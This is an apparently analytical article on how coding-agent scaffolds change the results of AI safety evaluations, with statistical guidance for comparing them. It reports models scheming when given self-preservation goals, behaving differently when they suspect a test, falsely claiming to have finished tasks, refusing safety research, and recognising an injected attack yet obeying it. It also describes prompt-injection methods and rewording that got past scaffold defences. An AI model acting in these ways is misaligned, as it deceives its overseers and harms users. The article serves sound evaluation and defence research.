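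Scaffold instructions can also make a model less honest. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions in system prompts to assert things it knew to be false. A scaffold with such a prompt would reduce honesty more in Mythos 5.1 than in a model that resists it.

### Sabotage tests in simulated workplaces

No comparable test of sabotage has run the same model in different commercial coding agents. The closest studies keep one scaffold and vary some of its parts.

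*SchemeArena* measures scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with what the user or developer wants. In each of its 400 simulated jobs, an agent has an ordinary task and access to files and tools. The jobs vary in whether the agent is also given a long-term goal of its own (such as avoiding replacement), whether there is pressure to pursue that goal, how much the prompt hints at a method, and what the agent is told about monitoring.

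Adding the long-term goal had the largest effect, and all five models then schemed at high rates. Hints helped the models act on their plans to scheme. Qwen models needed only light hints to scheme almost every time, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed ones. Telling an agent that only its actions were monitored increased scheming in several closed models.

A commercial coding agent wouldn't normally be told to preserve itself, so these rates don't predict how often Codex or Claude Code would scheme. Ruan and colleagues also kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during a trial run with a goal and a light hint. Every model ran in LangChain, a general toolkit for building agents. The results still show that a few lines in the instructions can greatly affect how often a model schemes. Most of the models are more than a year old, and newer ones may respond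 differently.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used a more realistic scaffold in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). To imitate Claude Code, the researchers inspected the requests it sends to Anthropic and copied its tools and its way of managing the conversation. A second model played the user and invented the tool results. In the scenario, the agent worked inside an AI company and had to help with safety research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. It could sabotage the research by doing it badly.

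Tests of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic judge flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 openly refused many tasks, often objecting to the purpose of the research. A refusal isn't sabotage, because the agent doesn't hide it. But it does remove an opportunity for sabotage, so a scaffold that produces more refusals might look safer on a sabotage test for that reason alone.

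Souly and colleagues also varied the agent's autonomy. In some runs it worked alone, with a tool for reporting that it had finished, and in others it worked with a simulated user. They found no clear pattern in refusals between the two, but the rule for ending an autonomous run did affect the results. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 sometimes reported finishing a task they had not attempted. The scaffold then sent automatic messages asking them to continue, and after two or three of these they sometimes did the work. If the scaffold had ended those runs at the first report, it would have recorded them as refusals.

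An incident outside the tests suggests that rule files can also affect a model's behavior. Sonnet 4.5, running in the real Claude Code, refused to help one of the researchers with a project that involved making models believe they were not being tested. It agreed after the researcher added a rule file explaining why the work was important. The early Opus 4.5 still refused with the same file in place. This may be an example of an interaction between model and scaffold, but one incident can't establish that.

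### Rare behaviour and models that suspect a test

Sabotage is harder to compare across scaffolds than injection, partly because it is rare. An injection test puts a harmful instruction in every attacked run, and a stolen file arriving at a dummy server is fairly clear evidence of success. In a sabotage test, the agent has to misbehave on its own, and someone then has to decide whether poor work was deliberate. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found misconduct aimed at finishing the user's task, including cases with checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no strategic deception over long tasks. If two scaffolds both produce zero cases in a few hundred runs, we still know very little about which is safer.

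Testers can get more cases of misconduct by making the scenarios more tempting, as *SchemeArena* did. That makes it easier to see a difference between scaffolds, but the difference may not exist in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The other difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and a scaffold can affect how often it does. Suppose $a$ is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, $r_T$ is its rate of misconduct in those runs, and $r_D$ is its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The measured rate is

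$$r = a\,r_T + (1-a)\,r_D$$

In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 4% of the runs it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs in scaffold A and 70% in scaffold B, the measured rates of misbehavior are 3.2% and 1.2%. Scaffold B looks much safer, but the rate would be 4% in both scaffolds if the model never suspected a test in real use.

Souly and colleagues showed that the scaffold affects how much models suspect they are being tested. They built their imitation of Claude Code on top of Petri, an open-source testing tool, and compared it with the original Petri. Sonnet 4.5 picked the original as more test-like 74% of the time, and all the models they compared mentioned the possibility of a test less often in the new version. When the new scaffold ran ordinary coding tasks, even the best model distinguished the results from real Claude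 Code sessions only 62% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

Even with realistic software, models could still tell the sabotage tasks apart from real sessions, often because the work was unusually sensitive. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real, so these percentages don't measure how much their behaviour changed. Newer models may voice this suspicion more often. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 did so more than other recent Claude models.

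*AutoHoney* also tries to make the tasks more realistic, by placing opportunities for sabotage in real production code. The most direct test of a scaffold effect would be to give one model the same opportunities in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. The tester would also need to record how often the model suspected a test in each product, which requires reading its reasoning. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the UK study, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its full reasoning. A scaffold that hides more of the reasoning could likewise make a model appear to suspect tests less often.

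## What besides safety can raise or lower an attack success rate?

A model that suspects a test may score better than it would in real use, but an attack success rate (ASR) can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the model's beliefs. For most attacks to succeed, the agent has to encounter the malicious content, act on it, get permission from the scaffold and complete the harmful action. The attack fails if the agent never opens the poisoned file, or if it writes a broken upload command. A tester who records only whether the attacker received the secret will score both runs the same as a refusal.

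The earlier formula, ASR = e × p × x, fits this sequence, with x covering both permission and completion. But it applies only to attacks that have to persuade the model. Code planted in a repository can cause harm without the model reading it.

### Harm from a file the agent never read

In their poisoned-repository benchmark, CIPR, Zhu and colleagues recorded how often GPT-5.4 in Codex read the poisoned file. When the user asked for the project's tests to be run, the model read the file in 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. The overall ASR was 44.7%. The rate for the other runs follows from

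$$\text{ASR} = r\,a_1 + (1-r)\,a_0$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs in which the model reads the file, $a_1$ is the ASR in those runs and $a_0$ is the ASR in the rest. Since 0.447 = 0.723 × 0.513 + 0.277$a_0$, $a_0$ is about 0.27, which means the planted code ran in about 27% of the runs in which the model never read it. The same calculation for installation gives about 50%.

| Task | File read | ASR if read | ASR if not read | Overall ASR |
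|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and build | 86.4% | 26.4% | about 50% | 29.6% |
| Run the tests | 72.3% | 51.3% | about 27% | 44.7% |

The "not read" figures are rough because the samples seem small. The percentages fit 11 successes in 22 installation runs and 12 in 44 test runs. But in the 23 successful attacks, the model had no chance to refuse, because it ran an ordinary command for the user and that command set off the attack. Training a model to recognise suspicious code wouldn't help here unless the agent also read everything it was about to run.

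For installation, reading the file was associated with a much lower ASR, and every alert came from a run in which the model had read it. For tests, reading was associated with a higher ASR. Reading probably didn't cause the harm, since an agent that struggles with failing tests is likely to open more test files and also to run them more often. The figures don't show whether the model read the file before or after the attack ran, so it may have had no chance to refuse in more than 23 runs.

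### Safer because it did less

The wording of the user's request also affected the ASR. Across all of CIPR's tasks with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the ASR was 25.8% for plainly worded requests and 20.5% for very terse ones. In one case, the agent had to add a missing command to a keyboard firmware project. With the plain request, it made 52 tool calls, ran six test commands and reached the poisoned tests. With the terse request, it made 37 tool calls, ran two test commands and stopped before reaching them.

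Zhu and colleagues conclude from this case that the agent was no more aware of security and "simply does less". Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest instead that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and discover the poisoned files. Their figures fit the first explanation better. If the agent had discovered more attacks, it should have raised more alerts, but the alert rate was 10.6% for terse requests and 12.7% for plain ones. The agent also completed fewer tasks when requests were terse, 54.7% against 62.3%.

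They also report how often the agent both completed the task and avoided the attack. By that measure, the terse requests lose their advantage, at 40.5% against 42.5%. The gap between tasks also shrinks. The ASR was 8.6% for fixing bugs and 45.5% for running tests, but the agent did both in 44.7% and 34.9% of runs, respectively. This measure relies on the completion figures already in doubt, so it is only a rough guide.

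### Equal step limits can be unfair

A run can also end before the attack has time to work. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write small tools for themselves and save them for later tasks. The attacker puts malicious examples in the library the agent consults, and the attack succeeds if the agent copies one into a new tool.

The scaffold searched this library in the same way for all six models, so each model received a malicious example in 78.4% of tasks. The models copied the example in 25.9% to 53.3% of those tasks, giving attack success rates from 20.3% to 41.8%. Because exposure was equal, the twofold difference must come from what the models did with the example.

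The experimenters then varied the step limit for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in mini-SWE-agent. The ASR was 21.6% with 5 steps, 23.5% with 10 and 41.8% with 15, and it rose no further with 20 or 25. The malicious example reached the model equally often at every limit. Stopping every run at 10 steps would therefore have produced an ASR little more than half that found with a longer limit.

In Claude Code, the same model needed a limit of 50 turns to finish writing its tool, so limiting both scaffolds to 15 steps would probably have made Claude Code look safer than it is. It is better to raise each scaffold's limit until its success on clean tasks stops improving, and then measure the ASR at that limit. A buyer who will use a tighter limit should also test at the tighter limit.

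The choice of tasks can also change the ranking of models. On SWE-bench Verified, the attack succeeded more often with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (41.8%) than with MiniMax-M2.7 (20.3%), but on SWE-bench Pro it succeeded less often with DeepSeek (24.6%) than with MiniMax (30.7%). The planted examples were tools for jobs such as running tests, and they matched some projects much better than others. With DeepSeek, the attack succeeded on 84% of the tasks from pytest, a testing tool, and on none from SymPy, a mathematics library.

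### Resistance to an action or to its wording?

Where an attack appears can affect its success rate as much as whether the agent sees it. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents debug a small to-do application whose server the attacker controlled. They placed identical malicious text in a document, in a log or in the error message that the server returned when a test failed. As part of the task, they told the agent to look at the text in each case, so exposure was the same. With GPT-5.4-mini in mini-SWE-agent, the ASR was 8.9% for the document, 35.6% for the log and 93.3% for the error message. When measuring exposure, evaluators therefore need to distinguish text in a file the agent happened to open from text in the feedback on its last command.

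Fu and colleagues then used the error message to deliver ten attacks, 15 times each, in mini-SWE-agent and in each model's native scaffold. For three of the attacks, the last column below shows results for reworded versions instead of the originals.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Native scaffold | Native, three attacks reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.7% | 61.3% (Codex) | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 58.7% (Claude Code) | 70.7% |

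Three attacks that the experimenters later reworded account for most of the drop in ASR that makes the native scaffolds look substantially protective. They were attempts to collect details of user accounts, loosen a file's permissions and add a login key. On the other seven attacks, the average ASR fell by 14 points in Claude Code but only 3 in Codex.

The three attacks originally used explicit commands, file paths or other wording that looked dangerous. The new versions described the same actions in the ordinary language of diagnosis and repair. The number of successful attempts rose from 2 to 23 out of 45 in Codex and from 0 to 18 out of 45 in Claude Code.

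Rewording the attacks helped them succeed, which wouldn't have happened if the scaffolds had blocked the actions themselves. At least part of the resistance was therefore to particular words, and a real attacker could find other words. About half the reworded attacks still failed in Codex, and 60% failed in Claude Code. It isn't clear whether the remaining resistance came from the scaffolds' instructions, from another safeguard or from training the models to work in those scaffolds.

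The reworded column is not a fair comparison with mini-SWE-agent either. The experimenters rewrote the attacks for the native scaffolds after seeing which ones failed, but tested mini-SWE-agent only on the original wording. Most of these attacks already succeeded so often on mini-SWE-agent that rewording could not have raised their success rates much. An exception was the login key attack on GPT-5.4-mini, which had added the key in only 40% of its runs on mini-SWE-agent.

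### Capability and vulnerability

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak negative correlation between an agent's capability and its ASR (r = −0.186) across six scaffolds running the model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The attack hides an instruction in a rule file, telling the agent to replace a common Python package with the attacker's lookalike. If less capable agents fail at harmful work as well as useful work, the correlation should be positive.

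That doesn't show that incompetence has no effect on the comparison. The ASR counted only tasks on which the agent had imported the correct package without an attack, which already excluded many of its failures. Also, if the correlation uses one point per scaffold, its 95% interval with six points runs from about −0.87 to 0.74, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

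On the same scaffold, more capable models were more vulnerable. In OpenHands, the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B imported the lookalike 23% to 50% of the time, depending on the package, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so at least 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow rule files more faithfully. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate because it is bad at following instructions, including the user's.

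They also tested the final step by measuring how often the resulting program ran and triggered the malicious code. In Aider, an open-source scaffold, the agent imported the lookalike in 98.3% of tasks using the plotting package matplotlib. The malicious code ran in only 45.1% of tasks where the agent's program had worked without an attack. Reporting only the second rate would understate how readily the agent obeyed.

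A closer look at Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how several kinds of failure can end up in one rate. The attack on the package numpy succeeded in 27 of 87 tasks (31%). The other 60 ended as follows:

- In 33, the agent wrote the import, found that the lookalike wasn't installed and went back to the real package.
- In 16, it recognised the instruction as suspicious and refused.
- In 11, it used the real package without comment.

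The agent had therefore initially followed the malicious instruction in 60 of the 87 tasks, or 69%. The ASR might have been that high if the lookalike had already been on the computer. Wang and colleagues deliberately left it for the agent to install, as a real victim's agent would usually have to. Declining to install an unknown package is useful protection, but it differs from spotting the attack in the rule file. A scaffold that installed missing packages automatically might lose that protection.

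In three of the 27 successful attacks, the model identified the attack and complied anyway. In at least one of these, it identified the attack only in its reasoning and then told the user to install the malicious package. An alert rate should count warnings that reach the user, and recognition in the reasoning should be reported separately.

### Other differences to control

The next table lists other differences that could affect a comparison. Except for the last one, their effects on the ASR of coding agents are largely unmeasured, so it would be wrong to assume they are small.

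| What differs | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | An agent that waits for an approval nobody gives looks safe | Match the permissions, check them with harmless actions, and test the default settings separately |
| Product version | An update changes the instructions or safeguards during the study | Fix the version, and alternate between products on the same days |
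| Reasoning effort | More reasoning may expose an attack or help complete it | Set the level explicitly, repeat at a second level, and record the tokens used |
| Access through a proxy | Translating requests may break tools or lose text | Run one model both directly and through the proxy, on clean and attacked tasks |
| Provider-side filters | The provider blocks a request before the model can respond | Count blocked requests separately, and include a model the tester hosts |
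| Training for a native scaffold | The model works better with the tools it learned on | Add a scaffold from neither developer, and compare clean-task success |
| Attacks tuned to one target | The other agents face attacks that suit them less well | Build equal numbers against each target, or tune against an agent outside the comparison |

Many scaffolds are built for a particular company's interface, so other models are often connected through a proxy. Wu and colleagues used one to connect DeepSeek-V4-Pro to both OpenHands and Claude Code, while Sonnet 4.6 connected to Claude Code directly. A faulty connection could produce a very low ASR, as probably happened to Qwen3-32B in AgentHazard. The model's name alone also may not identify what ran. Wang and colleagues ran some models in compressed form on their own computers and others through online services, and a compressed model may behave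 differently from the original.

Training for a native scaffold is the hardest of these factors to control, because an outside tester can't undo it. In a crossed design, its effect appears as part of the interaction between model and scaffold.

Permission settings with the same name can allow different actions on different scaffolds. "Automatic" may let one agent contact any server but restrict another to the project folder. Before the study, the tester can have each scaffold try the same harmless actions, such as writing a file outside the project and contacting a test server, and confirm that the outcomes match.

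### Replay or adaptive attacks?

A tester can replay the same set of attacks on every configuration, or adapt the attack to each one by revising it in response to the agent's behavior. The choice can change both the attack success rates (ASRs) and the gaps between agents. Wang and colleagues used both methods on four models in OpenHands, replaying an attack that had been tuned against Qwen3-Coder-30B. The table shows the average ASR over five packages, weighted equally.

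| Model | Replayed attack | Attack tuned to this model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 87.4% | 92.3% |
| GLM4.7-Flash-30B | 87.9% | 84.0% |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 58.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35.3% | 58.1% |

Under replay, Qwen2.5-Coder looks 23 points safer than Devstral. With attacks tuned to each model, the gap is 10 points, so much of Qwen2.5-Coder's apparent resistance came from a poor match with an attack built for another model. The numpy figures are somewhat doubtful, because two of the paper's tables give 81.8% and 24.7% for what looks like the same test of Qwen3-Coder. Without numpy, the gaps are 34 points under replay and 18 points with tuned attacks, so replay still exaggerates the difference.

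Replay is the fairer method when the attacker can't know which agent will encounter the attack, as with a poisoned public repository. It also suits studies of which component causes a difference, because every configuration faces the same attacks. But the attacks must not favour one configuration, so the tester should leave out any that were built against the model under test, as TrojanBench does in its comparisons.

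An adaptive attack is the better test when the attacker has a particular product in mind. Anyone can buy a subscription to Codex or Claude Code and practise on it, so a defence that stops only previously used wording gives little protection. To compare products, the attacker needs the same number of attempts against each one, the same information after each attempt and the same rule for stopping.

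The size of the budget matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time against one agent and 20% of the time against another. If attempts are independent, the chances that at least one succeeds are 46% and 93% after 12 attempts, and 92% and almost 100% after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, especially when the attacker learns from them, but allowing many attempts will still hide differences between agents. It helps to publish the success rate after one attempt, after five and so on, instead of only the final figure.

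Even when agents face the same number of attempts, an attack success rate can be low because the attacker can't learn from its failures. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested an automated attack on agents that used a web browser. The attack made up to five attempts on each of ten combinations of task and attack, and never succeeded in 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or 50 with GPT-5.4. It added random strings of text and was supposed to keep the best ones. But its only feedback was success or failure, and it stopped after a success, so it couldn't tell which failed strings were better than others. The test was closer to 50 random guesses per model than to an attack that adapts.

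Giving the attacker better feedback can raise the ASR considerably, even when the agent stays the same. In one of the rule-file tests, letting the attacker score a draft on the agent's whole run, instead of only the final code, raised the ASR from 57.0% to 83.9%. Testing each draft on one task instead of ten cut it from 83.9% to 21.5%. A product that hides its reasoning might therefore look safer in an adaptive test because the attacker gets less feedback. Hiding the reasoning may be a real obstacle to attackers, but the tester should say whether the attacker could see it.

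ASR depends on the starting set of attacks as well. Saban also ran handwritten attacks in malicious skill files against coding agents. Three methods averaged a 33.3% ASR against Sonnet 4.6, but all 40 successes came from one method, which worked every time. The other two failed in all 80 of their runs, so a study that included only those two would have measured an ASR of 0%.

### Numbers to publish beside the ASR

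Readers can spot many of these problems when a paper reports the ASR alongside the success rate on clean tasks, the share of attacked runs in which the agent encountered the planted content, and the alert rate. In this invented example, two agents have the same ASR.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 10% | 10% |
| Clean tasks completed | 80% | 35% |
| Attacked runs that met the content | 90% | 30% |
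| ASR among those runs | 11% | 33% |
| Alert rate | 60% | 3% |

Agent A usually encounters the attack and often warns the user. Agent B usually doesn't encounter it, and its attack success rate could triple if it did.

Clean tasks should include legitimate uses of the actions that the attacks exploit. Fu and colleagues included such tasks when they tested a strict security policy in the prompt. With the policy, the ASR was 6.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the models carried out only 60.7% and 20.7% of the matching legitimate requests. With a milder warning, they carried out 100% and 88.7% of those requests, and the ASRs were 94.7% and 66.0%. Ordinary coding tasks might not have revealed the strict policy's effect on legitimate requests, because few of them require an agent to change permissions or handle a password.

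Incompetence can also *raise* an ASR. In the browser study, GPT-4o's only recorded failure in six multi-step attacks was to stop work after a false message that the task was complete, but it couldn't do that task anyway. Saban therefore also reported some results only for tasks that the agent could complete without an attack. This check is sensible, but it can leave two agents with different sets of tasks. In one test, it left 18 runs for Sonnet 4.6 and 10 for GPT-5.4. A comparison should use only the tasks that both agents can complete.

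The ASR among exposed runs shouldn't replace the overall ASR, because a scaffold that keeps malicious content away from the model and still completes the task deserves credit for it. For repository poisoning, there should be two counts of exposed runs, one for runs in which the model read the planted code and one for runs in which the computer executed it.

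## How many runs does a fair comparison need?

Agents' behavior varies between reruns, and a benchmark contains only a sample of the attacks someone could write. Even with matched attacks and permissions, chance differences in a small study can therefore look like an effect of the scaffold. The benchmark *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) shows how this can happen.

### An 8.6-point gap between scaffolds

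ClawSafety tests personal agents such as OpenClaw on office work in five fields: software engineering, server maintenance, finance, healthcare and law. Each of its 120 cases is a 64-turn conversation in which the agent comes across malicious text in a skill file, an email or a web page. Each field has eight cases for each of these three channels. Wei and colleagues ran every case three times and recorded the majority outcome.

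They tested five models in OpenClaw, then ran one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two other scaffolds. Nanobot is a lightweight agent, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with a sandbox and network limits. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Sonnet 4.6.

| Scaffold | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
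| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold alone moved the overall ASR by 8.6 points. They give no confidence intervals or tests.

It isn't clear how many cases the two added scaffolds, NemoClaw and Nanobot, ran. With 40 cases per channel, each case changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so rates of 33.3% and 20.8% are impossible. The figures for both scaffolds all fit 24 cases per channel, or 72 in total. But the appendix lists 40 per channel and no smaller set, and the reported total of 2,520 runs is what seven configurations would need for all 120 cases.

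If the added scaffolds ran only a subset of the cases, the choice of cases alone could have produced the gap. Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in server maintenance as in law, so leaving out the law cases would raise the attack success rate in any scaffold.

Chance could also have produced it. For two independent sets of cases, the standard error of the difference between two rates is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

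With 48 successes in 120 cases for OpenClaw and 35 in 72 for Nanobot, the standard error of the difference is 7.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from −5.9 to +23.1 points. If Nanobot did run all 120 cases, the interval is −3.9 to +21.1. Either way, the results are compatible both with no scaffold effect and with Nanobot being 20 points worse.

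Wei and colleagues also point out that email attacks overtook skill attacks in Nanobot, the reverse of the order in OpenClaw. That reversal rests on three cases out of 24.

The evidence for differences between models is much stronger. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 had an ASR of 75.0%, which was 35 points higher than Sonnet 4.6's (interval: 23 to 47 points). ClawSafety is therefore good evidence that the choice of model affects ASR, but very weak evidence about how these three scaffolds differ.

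### Comparing the same cases

Some attacks work in almost any scaffold and others almost never do. The formula above makes no use of this. A paired analysis does, by looking only at the cases whose outcome changes with the scaffold. If $b$ cases succeed only in Nanobot and $c$ only in OpenClaw, out of $n$ cases that both ran, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$SE_{paired} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

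Suppose both scaffolds ran the same 72 cases, and the attack succeeded in 29 in OpenClaw and 35 in Nanobot. The difference is 8.3 points, but its precision depends on how the six extra successes arose:

| Succeeded only in Nanobot | Succeeded only in OpenClaw | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +1.9 to +14.7 points |
| 8 | 2 | −0.1 to +16.7 points |
| 20 | 14 | −7.4 to +24.1 points |

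The first row would be reasonable evidence of a scaffold effect, and the last would be almost no evidence. Readers can't tell the two apart from the published totals, which is a good reason to release the outcome of every case.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, since it requires no extra runs. Wang (2025) gives a rough idea of the gain in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finding that on many capability benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of one model's score. If that held for ClawSafety, 120 shared cases would give a standard error of about 4.5 points for the difference, and an 8.6-point gap would have an interval from about −0.2 to +17.4. Pairing would also have removed the doubt about which cases each scaffold ran.

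### What precision costs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study with separate cases for each configuration needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases in each. The denominator is squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

| What the study should detect | Cases per configuration | Runs in total |
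|---|---|---|
| 40% against 50%, separate cases | 385 | 770 |
| 40% against 50%, same cases, outcomes differ in a quarter of them | 189 | 378 |
| 40% against 45%, separate cases | 1,531 | 3,062 |
| 10-point interaction, two models in two scaffolds | about 770 | about 3,080 |

A 10-point interaction here means that changing the scaffold raises one model's ASR by 10 points more than the other's, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 2.5 points in each cell of the earlier formula. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each with its own noise, so the study needs twice as many cases per cell as a simple comparison. It also has twice as many cells, so it needs four times as many cases in total.

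By the same reasoning, ClawSafety's comparison of OpenClaw and Nanobot had an 80% chance of detecting a scaffold effect only if it was about 21 points or more. Few scaffold effects in other studies are that large.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

The easiest way to get more runs is to repeat the same cases, but repeats add less information than new cases would. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. Treating the 1,024 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the agent's score. For predicting its score on similar new tasks, the standard error is at least 2.6 points, because there are only 128 tasks.

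The right figure depends on whether the question is about accuracy on a fixed benchmark or accuracy on all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. For a fixed benchmark, only the variation between reruns matters, and it can be substantial. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks, and single-run scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which should in theory make its output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

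A safety claim usually concerns attacks that aren't in the benchmark, so it needs the wider interval. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases three times and found that the overall attack success rate stayed fairly stable. This is evidence that the result didn't come from one lucky run, but it doesn't show that another 60 cases would give the same rate.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each pairing of scaffold and model 52 times on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. With all 52 runs, they found that a larger model helped one scaffold more than the other two, but this difference was no longer distinguishable from chance when they scored the same programs on flights from a later year. Even hundreds of runs on one task may be a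 poor guide to results on another.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) gives a formula for dividing a fixed budget. Applied to attack cases, with $R$ runs in total and $K$ runs of each case, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true success rate between cases and $\nu$ is the average variance between reruns of one case. Suppose both are 0.12, which fits an ASR of 40%. With ClawSafety's budget of 360 runs per configuration, running 120 cases three times each gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, while running 360 cases once each gives 2.6.

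But new attacks take work to design. Wei and colleagues needed 23 rounds before their web attacks succeeded. They suggest that ClawSafety could grow to thousands of samples by varying the wording and the coworkers in the existing scenarios, but most of those samples would be close variants of the same 120 cases.

Another problem is that taking a majority vote over the repeats changes what the ASR means. An attack that works in 20% of runs succeeds in a majority of three runs only about 10% of the time. Averaging the three runs would have kept the ASR's ordinary meaning.

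### Analysing related runs

The simplest way to handle repeated runs is to average them within each case, subtract one configuration's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from the per-case differences, counting each case once.

The analysis should also group related cases into clusters. In one ClawSafety experiment, Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets when the files gave colleagues' names, but only 19 when they gave job titles. Each of eight cases contained five of the secrets, so the sample size is eight. No case could improve by more than five leaks, so at least five cases must have improved. If exactly five did, a simple test on cases gives a p-value of 0.06, and if all eight did, it gives 0.008. The effect is probably real, but it is less certain than it would be if the 40 secrets were independent.

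Clustered standard errors make this adjustment by adding the correlations within each group to the variance. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones.

The poisoned repositories of Zhu and colleagues have the same structure. Each scaffold had roughly 160 runs of the testing task, but they came from 20 projects. If the correlation between runs in the same project is 0.5, 160 runs are worth about

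$$\frac{160}{1 + (8-1)\times 0.5} \approx 36$$

independent ones. The 32-point gap between Codex and OpenCode then has an interval from 12 to 51 points, so it survives. The 17-point gap for installation has an interval from −1 to 36. Pairing the results by project would probably narrow both, but the installation gap needs that analysis before anyone relies on it.

Mixed-effects logistic regression handles all of this in one model. For model $m$, scaffold $s$ and case $i$, the log-odds of a successful attack are

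$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + u_i + v_{is}$$

The new terms are $u_i$, which describes how easy case $i$ is for the attacker in general, and $v_{is}$, which describes how much easier it is in scaffold $s$. The regression treats both as random draws from a wider population of cases. Without $v_{is}$, an analyst could mistake a scaffold's weakness on a few cases for a general one. Keller and colleagues found that this kind of regression gave narrower intervals than simple averages in tests of 22 models, but it requires more assumptions. A dozen cases are probably too few to fit it reliably.

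### Too many comparisons

A grid of four models and four scaffolds has 16 configurations and 120 possible pairs. If there were no true differences, about six pairs would look significant at the 5% level. Breaking the results down by channel or type of harm multiplies the number of comparisons, which would produce more false positives.

ClawSafety's 8.6-point figure is the largest of three gaps between scaffolds, so relying on it alone biases the comparison. A single test of all three gives a p-value of about 0.47, meaning that differences at least this large would arise by chance almost half the time if the scaffolds were equally safe.

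The best protection against false positives is to name one main comparison before running the study and label the rest exploratory. If several comparisons matter equally, Holm's method limits the risk of any false positive among them. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next smallest below 0.05/9, and so on until one misses its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, combines such corrections with paired and clustered analysis.

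### No significant difference, or no difference?

ClawSafety also doesn't show that the three scaffolds are equally safe. The interval from −5.9 to +23.1 includes both zero and differences that any buyer would care about.

To show that two configurations are equivalent, the tester first has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter to the decision. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, which means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The 90% interval for the difference between Nanobot and OpenClaw runs from −3.6 to +20.8 points, which extends beyond any sensible margin, so the test doesn't show that they are equivalent. A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough to ignore, as ReAct's was in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

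Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that a margin taken from the data can rule out larger effects but can't establish equivalence. The margin should also suit the risk. A margin of five percentage points might be tolerable when the ASR is around 40%, but not when it is 2%.

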